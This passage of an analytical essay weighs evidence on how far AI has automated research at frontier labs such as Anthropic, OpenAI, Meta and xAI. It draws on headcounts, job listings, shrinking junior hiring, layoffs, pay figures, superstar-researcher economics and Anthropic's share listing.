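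The labs don't claim to have nearly automated AI research either. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its warning thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing treats "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, as something the company must still achieve. A company selling shares has reasons to present itself as ordinary, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though that threshold is far short of AI doing nearly everything.

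At the other end, a share below about 10% looks too low for Anthropic unless nostalgebraist is mostly right. In the summer, agents could already do all of the engineering on two research projects, and engineering is a large part of research. The range is wider for Google and OpenAI because nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of either lab.

So a reasonable estimate is that AI was doing 20% to 70% of research work at Anthropic by late 2026, with the lower half of that range more likely if we count only tasks that need no human. The share is probably well above half for coding and well below half for choosing what to try and judging the results. The evidence doesn't fit near-complete automation at any frontier lab, so under all three predictions, the collapse in pay and the large layoffs shouldn't have happened yet. But engineer hiring could already have slowed, the gap in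 pay could have widened, or both.

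## Whether the labs stopped hiring: headcount, roles and layoffs

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown too fast to have had a general hiring freeze, but the mix of people they hire has changed. A growing share of their job listings are for people who sell AI or help customers use it, and few of the engineers and researchers Anthropic now hires are juniors.

### Headcount since 2023

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes took both figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The Information reported 770 staff at OpenAI in late 2023, and *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of about 4,500 in March 2026.

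| Lab | Date | Staff | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company filing |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Company filing |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press report |
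| OpenAI | End of 2026 | about 8,000 | Reported plan |

Anthropic's staff multiplied by about 2.7 a year from the end of 2024. OpenAI's roughly doubled each year between late 2023 and March 2026.

OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 people would continue this trend. Growing from 4,500 to 8,000 in a little over nine months would multiply its staff by about 2.1 a year, almost exactly its average rate since late 2023. Two months before the Financial Times reported the plan, Altman had told developers that OpenAI would slow its growth dramatically, but growth won't have slowed if the company carries out the plan. The newspaper's sources were two unnamed people, so the plan is weaker evidence than a count of actual staff.

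Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI has also been buying companies. In March 2026 alone, it announced deals for Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, and Promptfoo, which makes security tools for AI. Buying a small software company is partly a way to hire its engineers. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the planned hiring to a push to win business customers, whom OpenAI had been losing to Anthropic.

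Anthropic's growth seems to have sped up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, reports that the company tripled in size in about a year. If so, Anthropic had around 1,800 people in autumn 2025. It would then have added roughly 800 people in the first nine months of 2025 and 3,500 in the next twelve, or about three times as many per month.

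Growth this fast is strong evidence against the second prediction, that engineer hiring stops early, only if AI's share of Anthropic's research was in the upper part of the estimated 20% to 70% range. If AI's share was below about half, total staff rises under all three predictions.

Similar series don't exist for the other three labs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta publish only company-wide headcounts. CNBC reported in October 2025 that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which contains most of Meta's AI research, had just under 3,000 people. xAI has employed an unusually large number of data labelers, so its total headcount would be a poor guide to how many engineers it employs.

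### The cuts at xAI and Meta

In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 people, around a third of its data annotation team. These workers, whom xAI calls AI tutors, train the company's chatbot, Grok, by labelling data and correcting answers. xAI told them it was scaling back generalist tutors in favour of specialists in fields such as science, finance and medicine, and planned to make the specialist team ten times as large.

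xAI didn't claim that AI had taken over the annotators' work. Better models are still a plausible cause, because a chatbot that already writes as well as a typical annotator has little to learn from one, while a doctor can still correct its medical answers. So this may be a mild case of AI making less specialised work less valuable. It isn't a case of a lab replacing its engineers. xAI also kept recruiting for this kind of work: in March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles for people producing or labelling data.

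A month later, Meta cut about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, roughly a sixth of the division. The jobs were in Meta's older research group, FAIR, and in teams for AI products and infrastructure. Meta made no cuts to TBD Lab, a new group of highly paid recruits who were building its next models. Alexandr Wang, the division's head, said in a memo reported by Axios that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would have more responsibility.

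Meta's cuts look like a reorganisation. The company had spent the summer recruiting expensive researchers from its competitors and then shrank the teams around them. Wang explained the cuts in terms of communication between people, a reason that would apply even if AI couldn't write code.

Neither Meta nor xAI explained these cuts by saying that AI had made staff unnecessary, though Semafor noted that many US companies were citing AI when they cut jobs or paused hiring. Companies' own explanations for layoffs aren't very reliable, but this omission deserves some weight. Meta and xAI sell AI or depend on investors' belief in it, so they had more to gain than most from giving that explanation.

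None of the three predictions includes layoffs caused by automation this early, so the two cuts are little evidence for or against any of them. They show that a frontier lab can dismiss hundreds of people for reasons that no takeoff model includes, so future layoffs won't by themselves be evidence of automation.

### What the job listings show

Denain and Hutcheson categorized the open roles on the career pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they also compared the mix of roles with the mix a year earlier.

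| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go-to-market roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Roles helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |

The roles in the second row, which help customers adopt AI, are also counted in the go-to-market share in the first row. OpenAI's go-to-market share rose by ten percentage points, six of which came from these roles. Anthropic's rose by fourteen, also with six from these roles. They include Forward Deployed Engineer, Solutions Architect and AI Success Engineer. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of the products.

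These adoption roles are a little more informative than ordinary sales jobs, because Narayanan would expect them if fitting AI into organisations is slow and needs a lot of people. Many also require engineering skills. An engineer who connects Claude to a bank's systems counts as go-to-market staff in these figures, so part of the shift away from engineering may be engineers working in go-to-market teams instead.

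Listings for jobs outside go-to-market, which include engineering and research, probably rose in number even though their share of all listings fell from 83% to 69% at Anthropic and from 82% to 72% at OpenAI. Their number would have fallen only if total listings grew by less than 20% at Anthropic or 14% at OpenAI, and both companies were at least doubling their staff each year. Denain and Hutcheson give research's share only for March 2026 and no share for engineering, so their figures can't show whether research or engineering did worse.

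OpenAI had 21 open roles for its chip project, which made up 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 listings. Around 50 were for research and 200 for go-to-market work. To meet the reported plan's net increase of 3,500 people by the end of the year, OpenAI would have to hire about five people for every listing it had that March, by hiring several people from one listing, adding new listings or acquiring companies. If a research listing typically leads to more hires than a sales listing, the mix of listings understates research hiring.

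Many of the engineering roles were for new projects. Besides the chip roles, OpenAI had 15 for a portable device with a camera, 10 for its coding agent Codex and 7 for robotics. Google DeepMind had 9 for robotics and 2 for smart glasses. A lab that enters a new business needs engineers for it even if AI has made its existing engineers several times as productive. This is one way demand for software can grow as software gets cheaper, though chips and robots also need a lot of work with physical equipment, which AI helps with less.

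Anthropic was also recruiting for several teams that build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and workplaces in which models practise. OpenAI wanted researchers to work on producing such training automatically. The labs hire these people to make AI better at work that people now do. If they succeed, labs could stop needing other staff sooner, so some hiring that seems to support the first prediction could also help end the conditions that prediction depends on.

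### Fewer juniors among Anthropic's technical recruits

Wilmers and colleagues' study is the best evidence on who joined a lab, rather than whom it advertised for. They used Anthropic's employment records, interview scorecards, staff surveys and internal messages, along with 17 long interviews.

Juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, according to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Their share of all technical staff fell more slowly, from 21% to 14%, because it includes everyone who joined earlier. Over the same period, technical staff fell from 61% of the company to 56%. Technical hiring kept growing, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster.

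Applying these shares to the headcounts in the company's filing gives only rough numbers of people, because the dates don't match exactly.

| | End of 2024 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 940 | 5,300 | 5.6 times |
| Technical staff | about 570 | about 2,970 | 5.2 times |
| Junior technical staff | about 120 | about 420 | 3.5 times |
| Other technical staff | about 450 | about 2,550 | 5.7 times |
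| Non-technical staff | about 370 | about 2,330 | 6.3 times |

So Anthropic probably has more than three times as many junior technical staff as it did at the end of 2024. The number of juniors it hires per year may not have changed much, since their share of technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level while total technical hiring roughly tripled. These estimates are inconsistent with a freeze on junior hiring, and even more so with The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. But the yearly figures could hide a recent drop, because Anthropic's junior job postings fell particularly sharply after December 2025.

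The timing suggests AI was at least part of the cause. Staff in core technical teams started discussing lower demand for juniors in January 2026, and by April the engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a longer Chinese-language account of the study, adds that junior numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. Performance engineering, which makes programs run faster, changed especially quickly, and one interviewee said the kind of person the team needed had changed almost overnight.

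In an April 2026 survey, around a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers also said they were hiring less because of AI. A majority said they were hiring for different skills.

This order is slightly surprising. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates coding first and research taste later, so we would expect software managers to cut back before research managers. One possible explanation is that junior researchers spend much of their time running experiments that someone else has chosen, which is mostly coding. This fits Jack Clark's account in The Decoder that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Clark said Anthropic was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

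That supports the idea, central to the third prediction, that automating execution makes judgement more valuable. It fits less well with Fourie's model, in which cheaper execution makes a research leader's team grow until AI does about nine tenths of the tasks. Clark says leaders already need fewer junior people, though much less of the work is automated. Fourie's model treats all team members as interchangeable, so it can't represent a team that loses juniors and gains senior staff.

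Interview scorecards changed in the same direction. Assessments of technical candidates put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on expertise in a particular field. The share of assessments mentioning skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical candidates and from about 7% to 28% for non-technical ones. One hiring manager expected models to remain better in some fields than in others, and wanted people who could move between fields as the gaps changed. A lab that followed the first prediction closely would hire this way.

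Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic published the study ten days before filing for its stock market listing, and saying that Claude replaces junior staff advertises the product. This is a good reason to be careful about how much of the decline AI caused, but a weaker reason to doubt that the junior share fell. Employment records are harder to get wrong than managers' explanations, and Anthropic admits in the study that none of its measures to protect staff would help the people it didn't hire.

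A fall in the junior share while technical headcount rises partly supports the second prediction, in which junior hiring falls first. But the prediction also includes an early slowdown in engineer hiring as a whole, and the evidence suggests this did not happen. At most, technical hiring has grown more slowly than hiring in other departments.

The data also end just before a hiring freeze might be expected. If automation arrives at the end of 2027, the earlier break-even calculation puts the start of a freeze between September 2026 and spring 2027. Anthropic was still hiring up to September 2026, which rules out an earlier freeze there but not one that was about to begin.

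### Why Anthropic hires while AI writes its code

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that Claude Code writes "90 plus percent" of the company's code, as Business Today (2026) reported in May. According to The State of AI, Anthropic gave a slightly more cautious figure in June, saying Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production systems in May.

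Rao says the hiring has continued because AI makes staff faster and changes their work. They spend less time carrying out tasks and more time supervising AI that does. In economists' terms, he is treating employees and AI as complements. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more by selling the computing power its employees use to run Claude, but Rao considers internal use a better investment because it speeds up research and development.

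Rao also described the company's approach to recruitment as "talent density beats talent mass", meaning that a few excellent people are worth more than many good ones. This seems inconsistent with tripling in size in a year, but it fits the shift to experienced recruits and the possibility that Anthropic would have hired even more people without AI.

In Rao's own department, finance, Claude produces 90–95% of Anthropic's monthly financial review, and the team has built a library of more than 70 "skills" for it. Wilmers and colleagues still list finance among the departments where the company has been hiring intensively, which suggests that the number of jobs doesn't depend mainly on how much of the existing work AI does. Anthropic is raising tens of billions of dollars, signing huge computing deals and preparing to go public, so it has far more financial work than it did two years earlier,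 and the monthly review is a small part of that work.

Some of what AI does is also additional work, which doesn't displace anyone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that they used Claude in 59% of their work. They estimated that 27% of this Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. Multiplying the two suggests that about 16% of all their work wouldn't have been done without AI.

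The same survey found that more than half of the respondents could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Claude has improved a lot since then, so people can presumably delegate much more. But Wilmers and colleagues found that people still limited how much agents got done in 2026, because agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a human to give an instruction or confirm a result. Just reading everything their agents produced would take non-technical employees half of their working week.

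Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents, writing standing instructions for them and having them check one another. In the study, this "meta-work" rose from about 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

In spring 2026, the team that wrote the greetings users see on Claude's website built a system that guided agents to write such text. Within months, the team had moved on to writing prompts and tests for the models. No one had to lose their job, and the new work hardly existed before AI could do the old work. This is the clearest example at any lab of the movement that the first prediction describes, though it involved one small team whose skills happened to transfer well.

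If a shortage of human attention is holding back the agents, Anthropic could hire more juniors to read their output. It hasn't, probably because it takes experience to notice what is wrong with that output. A security engineer in the 2025 survey described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. Another junior might well approve it. If so, AI competes with juniors for the work of producing a first version and increases the demand for people who can judge it.

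This also makes it harder for labs to produce the people they want. Some respondents to the 2025 survey said junior colleagues came to them with questions less often because they asked Claude first. A lab that expects AI to acquire good judgement within two years has less reason to train new senior engineers than one that expects research to need people for another twenty. But a single lab can also hire experienced people from other companies, so the decline in junior hiring is weak evidence of how long the labs think people will be useful.

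### Anthropic's customers are hiring less

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers and two colleagues conducted 66 interviews at 58 US businesses that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, trucking companies and startups. About two-thirds said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described eliminating a position and dismissing the person who held it, according to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026).

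Most of the reductions came from businesses that expected to grow without the extra staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who left. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after an AI agent started checking documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mostly to help introduce the tools.

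*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out that two-thirds isn't an estimate for the whole economy, because the interviewers chose businesses to cover a wide range. All of the businesses are also paying customers of the company that interviewed them, so they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than average. Managers who had just laid off many staff might also not volunteer to talk about it.

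Within these limits, the interviews match the order of events in the second prediction quite well: hiring falls first, people who leave aren't replaced, and layoffs are rare. But the reason may differ. In the second prediction, a lab stops hiring because it expects AI to take over the work soon. Anthropic's customers mostly seem to be hiring less because AI has already made their staff more productive.

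A company can grow very fast and still be hiring less because of AI, since the comparison is with how many people it would have hired without AI. In a year when Anthropic tripled in size, a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The labs' growth therefore doesn't show that AI increases hiring there while reducing it at ordinary companies.

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the following year. At the earlier ratio, the company would have needed about 25,000 people for its latest revenue instead of 5,300. Better models and more chips account for much of that difference, so it doesn't mean that AI replaced 20,000 jobs. But the difference is similar to one startup's estimate, in the interviews in Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), that it would need four times as many staff without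 AI.

So labs and customers may be responding to AI in much the same way, except that sales at the labs have grown faster than output per person. In terms of Bessen's formula, workers at both have become more productive, but demand for their products has grown by different amounts.

Anthropic's customers also reassigned staff. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes an interview about moving jobs towards work that AI can't yet do. Faisal gives code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions as examples of the bottleneck tasks that companies moved staff to. Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors still learn to recognise bad ones.

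Nine of the businesses cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer support and legal services, while only two dismissed their own staff. Offshore contractors were particularly affected. If labs are doing the same, the cuts won't appear in their headcounts. Most labs leave data labelling to outside firms, and Anthropic uses an outside service to handle some of its internal support requests, so the first people to lose work to AI at a frontier lab may be employed by outside firms rather than by the lab.

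## Whether pay rose, and for whom

A lab can start to value its best researchers more without hiring more of them, so pay data can show changes that headcounts don't. Average pay at the labs is very high and probably rose a lot between 2024 and 2025. There is little sign that it kept rising in 2026, though the figures are too rough to rule it out. The pay gap between the top researchers and everyone else widened in 2025, mostly because of a few offers from Meta.

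News reports about lab pay often mix four different things:

- Salary is the cash an employee receives each year.
- Grant value is what shares or options are worth on the day the lab awards them. The lab spreads this amount over the years in which the employee earns the award, and records it as stock-based compensation.
- Later value is what the same shares are worth after their price has changed.
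- An offer is a package that a lab proposes to one person, who may turn it down or leave before earning most of it.

Suppose an engineer has a salary of $400,000 and receives shares worth $2 million, earned over four years. The lab records a cost of $900,000 a year. If the share price then rises tenfold, the shares are worth $20 million, but the recorded cost is still $900,000, and the lab hasn't decided that the engineer is worth more. So salary and grant value are the best measures of what a lab is willing to pay for someone's work, while the recorded cost and the later value of the shares can be misleading.

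### Cost per employee at Anthropic

Anthropic recorded $1.7 billion of employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that this was $106,920 per person per month across the company's 5,300 staff, or about $1.28 million a year.

Most of the $1.7 billion is probably stock. Anthropic's stock-based compensation for the quarter was $1.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). If the $1.7 billion includes that stock, each person receives an average of about $810,000 a year in stock and costs about $475,000 in salary, bonuses and benefits. If it doesn't, salary, bonuses and benefits alone average $1.28 million a year per person, which is hard to believe when 44% of the staff are non-technical.

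Anthropic also had $2.0 billion of "non-cash charges related to our donation matching program", according to its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The programme matches what employees give to charity. Adding these charges to compensation would more than double the monthly figure, to about $230,000 per person, but they aren't pay because employees don't receive the money.

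One quarter's figure doesn't show a trend. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. For 2024 and 2025, the available figures give only upper limits on this spending. Operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), so staff cost at most about $5.3 billion. The same method gives a limit of about $0.9 billion for 2024.

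The true figures must be lower, because Anthropic also paid for offices, lawyers and marketing. The revenue, operating loss and computing costs reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) imply that personnel made up about 40% of non-computing costs in the first half of 2026. The last column of the table is a guess that applies the same share to the two earlier years.

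| Period | Staff cost | Average staff (estimated) | Monthly cost per person | If staff were 40% of non-computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | at most $0.9 billion | 620 | at most $124,000 | about $50,000 |
| 2025 | at most $5.3 billion | 1,600 | at most $277,000 | about $111,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $3.2 billion | 3,100–3,550 | $150,000–172,000 | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | 4,630–4,860 | $117,000–122,000 | |

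(The last row is higher than Kabir's figure because it uses average staff over the quarter, and Kabir uses staff at the end of it.)

Cost per person almost certainly rose between 2024 and 2026. Even if all of Anthropic's 2024 spending outside computing had gone to its staff, each of them would have cost only about as much as in the third quarter of 2026. The size of the rise is much less certain because it depends on the 40% share, which could easily have been 25% or 60% when the company was small.

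Cost per person appears to have fallen during 2026, which is more surprising and doesn't depend on that assumption. If Anthropic had had 5,300 people throughout the first half of the year, each would have cost $101,000 a month. It had far fewer, so the actual cost per person was higher. Unless the two totals cover different things, cost per person rose by at most 6% between the first half of the year and the third quarter, and more likely fell.

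### OpenAI's average, and when its staff receive it

OpenAI's UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Wages came to about £87.3 million and share awards to about £168 million, according to a Chinese financial site's article on the same accounts (东方财富网, 2026, *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励*). That is around £790,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares per person. The total per person was more than double the 2024 figure.

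This is the clearest rise in average pay at any lab, but it covers only 110 people. Ten senior researchers on £10 million a year each would make up nearly two fifths of the bill. If OpenAI moved a few such people to London, the average could double without anyone getting a raise.

Company-wide figures, by contrast, suggest that average stock compensation at OpenAI fell from 2024 to 2025. The Information put the company's stock-based compensation for 2024 at $4.4 billion, or about $2.6 million for each of its roughly 1,700 employees that autumn. For 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported an average of about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. OpenAI expected the total to grow by about $3 billion a year, which implies about $9 billion in 2026. If it also reaches 8,000 employees by the end of that year, as it reportedly plans, its headcount will average about 6,000 and stock compensation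 will again be about $1.5 million per employee.

Pay cuts probably don't explain the drop of about 40% between 2024 and 2025. Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it gave staff units that entitled them to a share of future profits, so their cost in 2024 may not be comparable with the cost of ordinary shares. Dividing by staff numbers from a single month is also crude for a company whose staff doubles every year. If a few hundred early employees hold the largest awards, hiring thousands of people on smaller ones lowers the average without reducing anyone's award.

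OpenAI also changed when its staff get paid. New employees used to wait a year before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep if they left. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and removed it in December. In August 2025, it gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers a special award, paid over two years.

A lab that expected the collapse in the third prediction would pay a lot early and promise little for later. Faster vesting is a small step in that direction, but OpenAI didn't reduce what it promised for later years, and it told staff that it wanted new hires to take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. An award spread over two years mostly gives people a reason to stay, which OpenAI needed in the summer, when Meta was trying to hire its staff.

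### Meta's offers

In mid-2025, Meta began recruiting researchers from its competitors for a new AI lab. Three of the reported offers got most of the attention.

| Reported offer | Who reported it | What Meta or the recruits said |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses, and more than that in yearly pay, for many OpenAI staff | Sam Altman, on a podcast in June 2025 | Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few leadership roles attracted such offers and that they weren't simply signing bonuses; a recruit from OpenAI denied getting one |
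| About $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher | The New York Times | The researcher joined Meta after turning down about half as much |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for another researcher | The Wall Street Journal | A Meta spokesperson called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that the value of any package depends on the share price |

Meta confirmed that it had made very large offers to a few people, but disputed how many offers there were and what they contained. Altman had a reason to make his competitor look desperate, while Meta had an incentive to play down the numbers to its other staff and to future recruits. Independently checking the exact sums would require seeing the contracts.

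Even the middle offer averages $62.5 million a year, about 49 times what the average Anthropic employee costs. A few such contracts can also badly distort an average. If Meta paid 20 people $60 million a year each, that alone would add $400,000 a year to the average cost of the roughly 3,000 people in its AI division, even if the other 2,980 got no raise.

The largest packages are also the ones people are least likely to collect in full. In September 2026, according to Kabir, a researcher left Meta one year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. How much the researcher kept depends on the vesting terms. One year of a $1 billion package would be worth $250 million if it vested evenly over four years, or about $167 million if it vested over six. Either would be among the highest sums any employee has ever earned in a year, but only a quarter or a sixth of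 the headline figure. The amount could be far lower if most of the package depended on targets or on Meta's share price.

It isn't clear how often labs made offers like these in 2026. If Meta made fewer, that would be only weak evidence that top researchers had become less valuable, because Meta had already staffed its new lab. A researcher who leaves a fast-growing company gives up unvested shares, and a competitor has to replace their value. The size of an offer therefore depends partly on how well the researcher's current employer is doing.

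Anthropic refused to take part in this bidding. In July 2025, Amodei said the company paid everyone at a given level the same and wouldn't change this to match Meta's offers to individuals. He thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally good colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had picked them.

Most of Anthropic's staff stayed, and they were no worse off financially for it. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $12 million in September 2025 were worth about $98 million at the listing. An ordinary senior employee could therefore end up with as much as Meta's most famous offers, even though Anthropic never decided to pay that much.

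### Why small differences in skill produce large differences in pay

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the top researchers at frontier labs earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. A difference in ability much smaller than tenfold could produce this gap, through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

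The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger number of slightly worse people would be a poor substitute for that person. Popular musicians meet both conditions. Taylor Swift made an estimated $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular singers made between $5 million and $25 million. Everyone who prefers her songs can listen to them at once, and two Ed Sheeran songs don't replace one of hers for those listeners, so she can earn several times as much as other singers without being several times as good.

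Plumbers can't serve millions of people at once, so a slightly better plumber earns only slightly more. In the US, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

AI researchers meet the first condition because a lab serves the same few models to all of its customers. ChatGPT alone has almost a billion users. Suppose choosing the better of two researchers would raise a lab's yearly profit by 0.1%. For the same difference in skill, a lab that makes $100 million a year would pay up to $100,000 extra, and a lab that makes $50 billion would pay up to $50 million.

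Researchers meet the second condition because compute for experiments is scarce. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they end up with the same two insights.

If the lab had enough chips for twenty experiments, it could instead have two very good researchers run ten each. If their experiments were different enough, they would find four insights in total, one more than the superstar finds with ten. So the less compute a lab has for experiments, the less it can make up for weaker taste by hiring more people.

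Suppose, in the same example, that each insight is worth $40 million a year to the lab, and that many very good researchers are available for $1 million. The superstar brings in $40 million more than any of them, so the lab would pay the superstar up to $41 million. A person who is 1.5 times as good at finding insights could then earn 41 times as much.

The superstar gets that much only if another lab would bid nearly as high. If there were many superstars, hiring another would add little, so each would earn less. Epoch AI points to a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of one more researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. This happens because the researchers search independently and keep finding the same ideas.

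Epoch AI lists several other reasons for high pay at the top, which the superstar effect doesn't include:

- Labs see themselves as racing for a market that could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so they might pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning.
- Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run.
- Many of them also manage teams, so part of their value comes from making other people more productive.
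- Labs may simply be wrong about how much researcher quality matters.

Top pay is therefore a poor measure of how much better the top researchers are, which matters for takeoff models that include research taste. If a hundredfold difference in pay came from a hundredfold difference in quality, an AI that matched the best researchers would speed up research far more than one that matched average researchers. But that gain might be fairly small if most of the pay difference comes from the superstar effect. Epoch AI says it doesn't know of a good way to measure researcher quality directly.

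Epoch AI expects the effect to get stronger. More people will use AI and each will use it more, so a small improvement to a model will be worth more. Researchers will also increasingly manage large numbers of AIs, which should most benefit people with good research intuitions and long management experience. The essay concludes that $100 million a year "quite literally might not be enough".

This is plausible for the next year or two, but it depends on compute staying scarce and on AI not acquiring good research taste, which would end the scarcity of that taste. Labs are buying compute very quickly, and if they could run far more experiments per researcher, several good researchers might be an adequate substitute for one excellent one. If large experiments get more expensive just as quickly, compute will stay scarce and this won't happen.

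The timing of Meta's offers also fits the superstar effect better than automation. Meta made them in mid-2025, shortly after METR's experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers down and before most of the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic. In the third prediction, pay for research taste rises because AI does most of the other work, but AI wasn't doing most of that work in mid-2025. The superstar effect requires only a large market, scarce compute and competing employers, all of which already existed.

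### What Anthropic's staff held when it listed

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026. At that price, the shares tied to employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has worked long enough. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to use all their options, at an average of $2.91 per share, which lowers the average value per employee to about $42.9 million before tax.

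This is 33 times Anthropic's annualized cost per employee in the third quarter, mostly because the share price rose. For tax reasons, US companies normally set an option's exercise price at the share's value on the grant date. An option can't be worth more than the share it buys, so if Anthropic followed this practice, all of its outstanding options were worth at most $5.2 billion when it granted them. At $83 a share, they were worth $142 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising them, so at least 96% of that value comes from the rise in the share price since the grants.

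Employees had yet to earn the stock units, which were worth another $85.2 billion. At the third quarter's rate of stock-based compensation, Anthropic would take 20 years to record that much in costs, whereas awards at technology companies usually vest over about four. The likely reason is that Anthropic granted most of these units, too, when its shares were much cheaper. Or some units may have required a listing as well as continued employment, in which case accounting rules would have delayed their cost until the listing.

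The value of these options and units has little to do with current pay. On the first day of trading, the shares reached $115.10, which made the same options and units worth about $90 billion more than at the opening of the sale. Employees' work had not become more valuable to Anthropic that morning, but the gain over those few hours came to $17 million per employee, or about 13 years of compensation at the third-quarter rate.

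The shares are also distributed unequally, which the average doesn't show. At least 400 early employees had holdings worth $100 million or more, according to CNBC figures cited in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). Roughly that many people had joined by early 2024, so start date seems to matter at least as much as role. An excellent researcher hired in 2026 may well have less Anthropic stock than a recruiter hired in 2023.

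Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. After selling, some of the most experienced employees won't need a salary. Anthropic may have to pay them more to keep them, so pay could rise in 2027 for a reason unrelated to how much of the research AI is doing.

### Pay by role, and whether any fall has appeared

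The three predictions differ mainly in what they imply for engineers, typical researchers and the best researchers. Company-wide pay averages combine these groups with salespeople and lawyers, and there is much less evidence on pay by role.

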